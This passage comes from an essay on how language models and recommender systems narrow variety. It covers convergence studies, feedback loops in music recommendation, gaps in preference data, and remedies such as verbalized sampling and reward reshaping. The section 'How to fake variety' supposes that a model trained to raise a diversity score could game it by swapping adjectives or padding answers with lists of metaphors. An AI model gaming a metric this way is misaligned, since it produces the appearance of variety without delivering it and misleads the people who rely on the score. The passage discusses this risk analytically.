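The baseline for these numbers was the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which was only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that this baseline makes almost any set of answers look uniform. Two descriptions of a holiday in Spain will be more alike than a description of the holiday and an explanation of a tax form. They instead used a baseline of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same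 request. These had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and between 20 and 32 per cent of the pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is still some convergence, but much less than the first comparison suggested.

They also re-examined the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had reported two main groups of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. In 750 new answers from 15 more recent models, 80.5 per cent used the river and only 13.6 per cent used the weaver, which was less common than a sculptor or a pickpocket. Of the twelve topics they tried, time produced some of the least varied answers.

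Neither study shows whether people would do any better. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and a group of people might choose it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot study to find out, but didn't use the results because they suspected that most of the supposedly human answers came from language models.

Such comparisons also cover only what a model produces alone, whereas many people use models to help with their own work. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser reported that help from generative AI made individual stories more creative but reduced the variety among them. The models of that time are now old, so the size of the effect may have changed. People may not notice the loss of variety, because each writer sees that her own story has improved, and only someone who reads all the stories can see that they have become more alike.

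### Learning from choices the system has shaped

Recommendations can narrow variety even if people have no preference. In another constructed example, a woman likes folk and jazz equally and plays whatever her music service offers. By chance, 55 per cent of the first week's songs are folk. To offer more of what she plays most, the service sets each week's shares of folk and jazz in proportion to the squares of the previous week's plays.

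| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of folk | 55% | 60% | 69% | 83% | 96% | 99.8% |

By the sixth week, her record looks like that of someone who hardly ever plays jazz. The service's own offers shaped that record, but the service uses it as evidence of her taste. The loop depends on the squaring, because the share would stay at 55 per cent if the service merely matched its offers to her plays. The loop also weakens if she gets bored and looks for some jazz herself, which is one practical benefit of boredom.

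The effect across listeners depends on whose plays the music service counts. If it learns from each listener separately, someone who starts with slightly more folk will end up with only folk, and a neighbour who starts with slightly more jazz will end up with only jazz. Each then hears less variety, but their tastes differ more from each other's. If the service pools everyone's plays and folk has a small lead, everyone ends up with folk.

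Language models can get into a similar loop, because companies learn what people prefer by asking them to choose between answers that models wrote. A preference can't show up in the data if none of the answers satisfies it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot for help with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers only secular replies, religious users can choose the best of those, but the company will learn nothing about the reply they wanted.

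To see how often this happens, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as one for travel advice, each with four possible answers. One was a model's ordinary answer. The researchers chose the other three to express different values, with two at opposite ends of a scale and one in between. They used two scales, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on security to an emphasis on self-expression.

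Within every country, people's choices varied widely on both scales. The researchers then put the same requests to 21 language models, and nearly all of their answers in English fell in the secular, self-expressive corner. Only 41 per cent of people had preferences within the range the models covered.

The other 59 per cent would not necessarily dislike the models' answers. Many had preferences near the middle of the scales, and the main analysis left out every choice in which someone preferred the model's ordinary answer to the three alternatives. The study is also about values rather than fun. Its evidence on the loop is stronger. When the researchers drew four answers from a model in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15 per cent of the time on average. Four standard ways of adapting a model had limited success in teaching it such preferences, even with an existing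 set of choices designed to be diverse.

Making the models choose their words more randomly didn't reliably help. Replies can differ greatly in wording and still express the same values.

### Asking for several answers

The simplest remedy is to ask for more than one answer. Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked a model for four answers at once that represented diverse values. The share of four-answer sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 per cent, although the instructions did not mention tradition. Training on data collected this way from one model captured people's preferences much better than training on data collected the usual way from 21 models. The models could evidently express the other values but seldom did so by default.

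*Verbalized Sampling* asks the model for a distribution of answers, for example five jokes about coffee with the probability of each. It argues that the most likely single joke is always the same one, while the most likely list of five contains five different jokes. In tests on poems, stories and jokes, this method produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as a plain request did, as measured by embeddings. Thirty people per task also rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

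| Task | One answer at a time | A plain list | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list. Asking for probabilities as well made more difference for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested Verbalized Sampling on simple questions with many correct answers and found it no better than asking for all the answers. With up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 93 per cent of the possibilities when simply asked for them all and 78 per cent with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. Llama 8B, a smaller model, covered 92 and 89 per cent.

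A list of options adds variety only if someone uses more than the first. If an assistant writes five plans for a man's Saturday but shows him only the one with the highest expected approval, he will get the same kind of Saturday as before. Even if he sees all five, he may choose the most familiar one every time.

### Changing what the training rewards

Engineers can also change the training so that the model no longer settles on a single answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to the aim of maximising average reward, and argues that the usual penalty for moving away from the starting point restrains it but needs careful adjustment. Its alternative divides the reward for each outcome by that outcome's probability, so that rare successes count for more. The model then gives answers in proportion to their rewards.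 In the first example, A would appear 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a rule that makes every sufficiently good answer equally likely. The designer sets a threshold τ and picks one answer z above it, usually the one that the starting model favours most. Every answer y with a reward of at least τ then receives an adjusted reward:

R′(y) = R(z) + β × (log P₀(z) − log P₀(y))

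The second term raises the reward for an answer that starts out unlikely. If answer A starts with a probability of 80 per cent and answer B with 20 per cent, β is 0.05, and both pass the threshold, then A keeps its reward of 0.60 and B receives 0.67, which is just enough to bring both to 50 per cent. In tests on language models and on models that design chemicals, the method improved the quality and diversity of the results.

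These methods suit problems where any good answer will do, such as a search for new drugs. They work less well when people's tastes differ, because the model still doesn't know who prefers what. With A and B at 50 per cent each, half of people get the answer they want, fewer than when everyone got A. The threshold also works against minority tastes. A hobby that one person in twenty loves and nobody else likes has an average approval of 0.05, so any sensible threshold would exclude it.

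Training a separate system for each group helps only if the designer divides people into groups whose most popular choices differ. Suppose there are two equal groups, and 60 per cent of people overall prefer A to B. If 80 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other prefer A, the first group gets A, the second gets B, and 70 per cent of people get what they prefer. If the figures are 65 and 55 per cent, both groups get A and only 60 per cent do, the same as with a single system. The survey of ideal lives resembles the second case. A happy life was the most popular choice in all nine countries, so national systems that each served their country's most popular choice would all build the same kind of life.

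A separate system for every person avoids this problem, but may still narrow each life. Suppose a man wants folk music on six evenings out of ten and jazz on the other four. A system that uses only his overall preference, and picks the music he is most likely to want each evening, will play him folk every time. This is the same 60–40 problem as before, but within one person's preferences. Like the man who alternated between two songs, he needs a system that takes account of what he has just heard.

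### How to fake variety

It may seem easier to measure variety and reward it directly. A common measure is the effective number of options,

N = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of option i. Two equally common answers give 2. With the shares in the first example, N is 1.79 at β = 0.2 and 1.09 at β = 0.05, which means that the model behaves almost as if it had only one answer.

The formula counts whatever the designer treats as different. If two river metaphors with different adjectives count as two options, a model can raise its score by changing adjectives. Embeddings are meant to prevent this by comparing meanings, but they also respond to style. Schaeffer and colleagues told 15 models to answer as a poet known for startling imagery. One embedding measure of variety rose from 13.8 to 44.8, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that could easily be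 due to chance.

The instruction reduced the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. But the share of all answers that the researchers couldn't classify roughly doubled, and an answer may be hard to classify because it is original or because it is obscure.

Listing many ideas in one answer can also inflate a score that counts them. In the answers about time, the effective number of metaphors was 6.2, but some models had listed several metaphors instead of choosing one, and without the lists the number dropped to 1.9. These models weren't cheating, since nobody was rewarding them for variety, but a model trained to raise the score could learn to add a long list of metaphors to every answer.

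Human judges could catch many such tricks if a favourable rating required more than difference. They could ask whether somebody who had enjoyed one answer would get anything new from the next, or whether different people would choose different ones. Answering either question takes longer and costs more than applying a formula, and neither has one right answer for everybody. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that models' scores matched the average rating less well where people disagreed. An automatic judge may therefore be least reliable on the answers that matter most for variety.

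### Leaving the choice to people

If each person chooses for themselves, nobody has to calculate an average or define variety. The 60 people can have A and the 40 can have B, and anyone who tires of one can switch to the other. This only works if B is still available, so a system would have to keep offering things that few people have chosen lately.

People also need to know what they are turning down. The Chicago commuters had to be pushed into the conversations they enjoyed. A music service could occasionally play an unfamiliar song and make it easy to skip. This would interfere much less than choosing a varied life for the listener, and her reaction would be better evidence of what she wants than a record of songs she never had the chance to refuse.

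Jiang and colleagues argue that models should preserve variety by default, because leaving users to find the right settings puts too much of the burden on them. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that companies can add suitable instructions that users don't see. Both groups are probably right that most people will never change a setting, so whoever picks the default will influence what millions of people read and hear.

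Some people will use their freedom to choose repetition. Carlsmith says various friends of his endorse values that would allow the best experience to repeat forever, an outcome Yudkowsky thinks would make the future worthless. They might change their minds on reflection, but Carlsmith points out that nobody has shown they would. A system that imposed novelty on everyone would give these people lives they don't want and make them more like everybody else. A woman who happily plays the same song every evening adds to the variety of listening in her neighbourhood, even though her own listening never varies.
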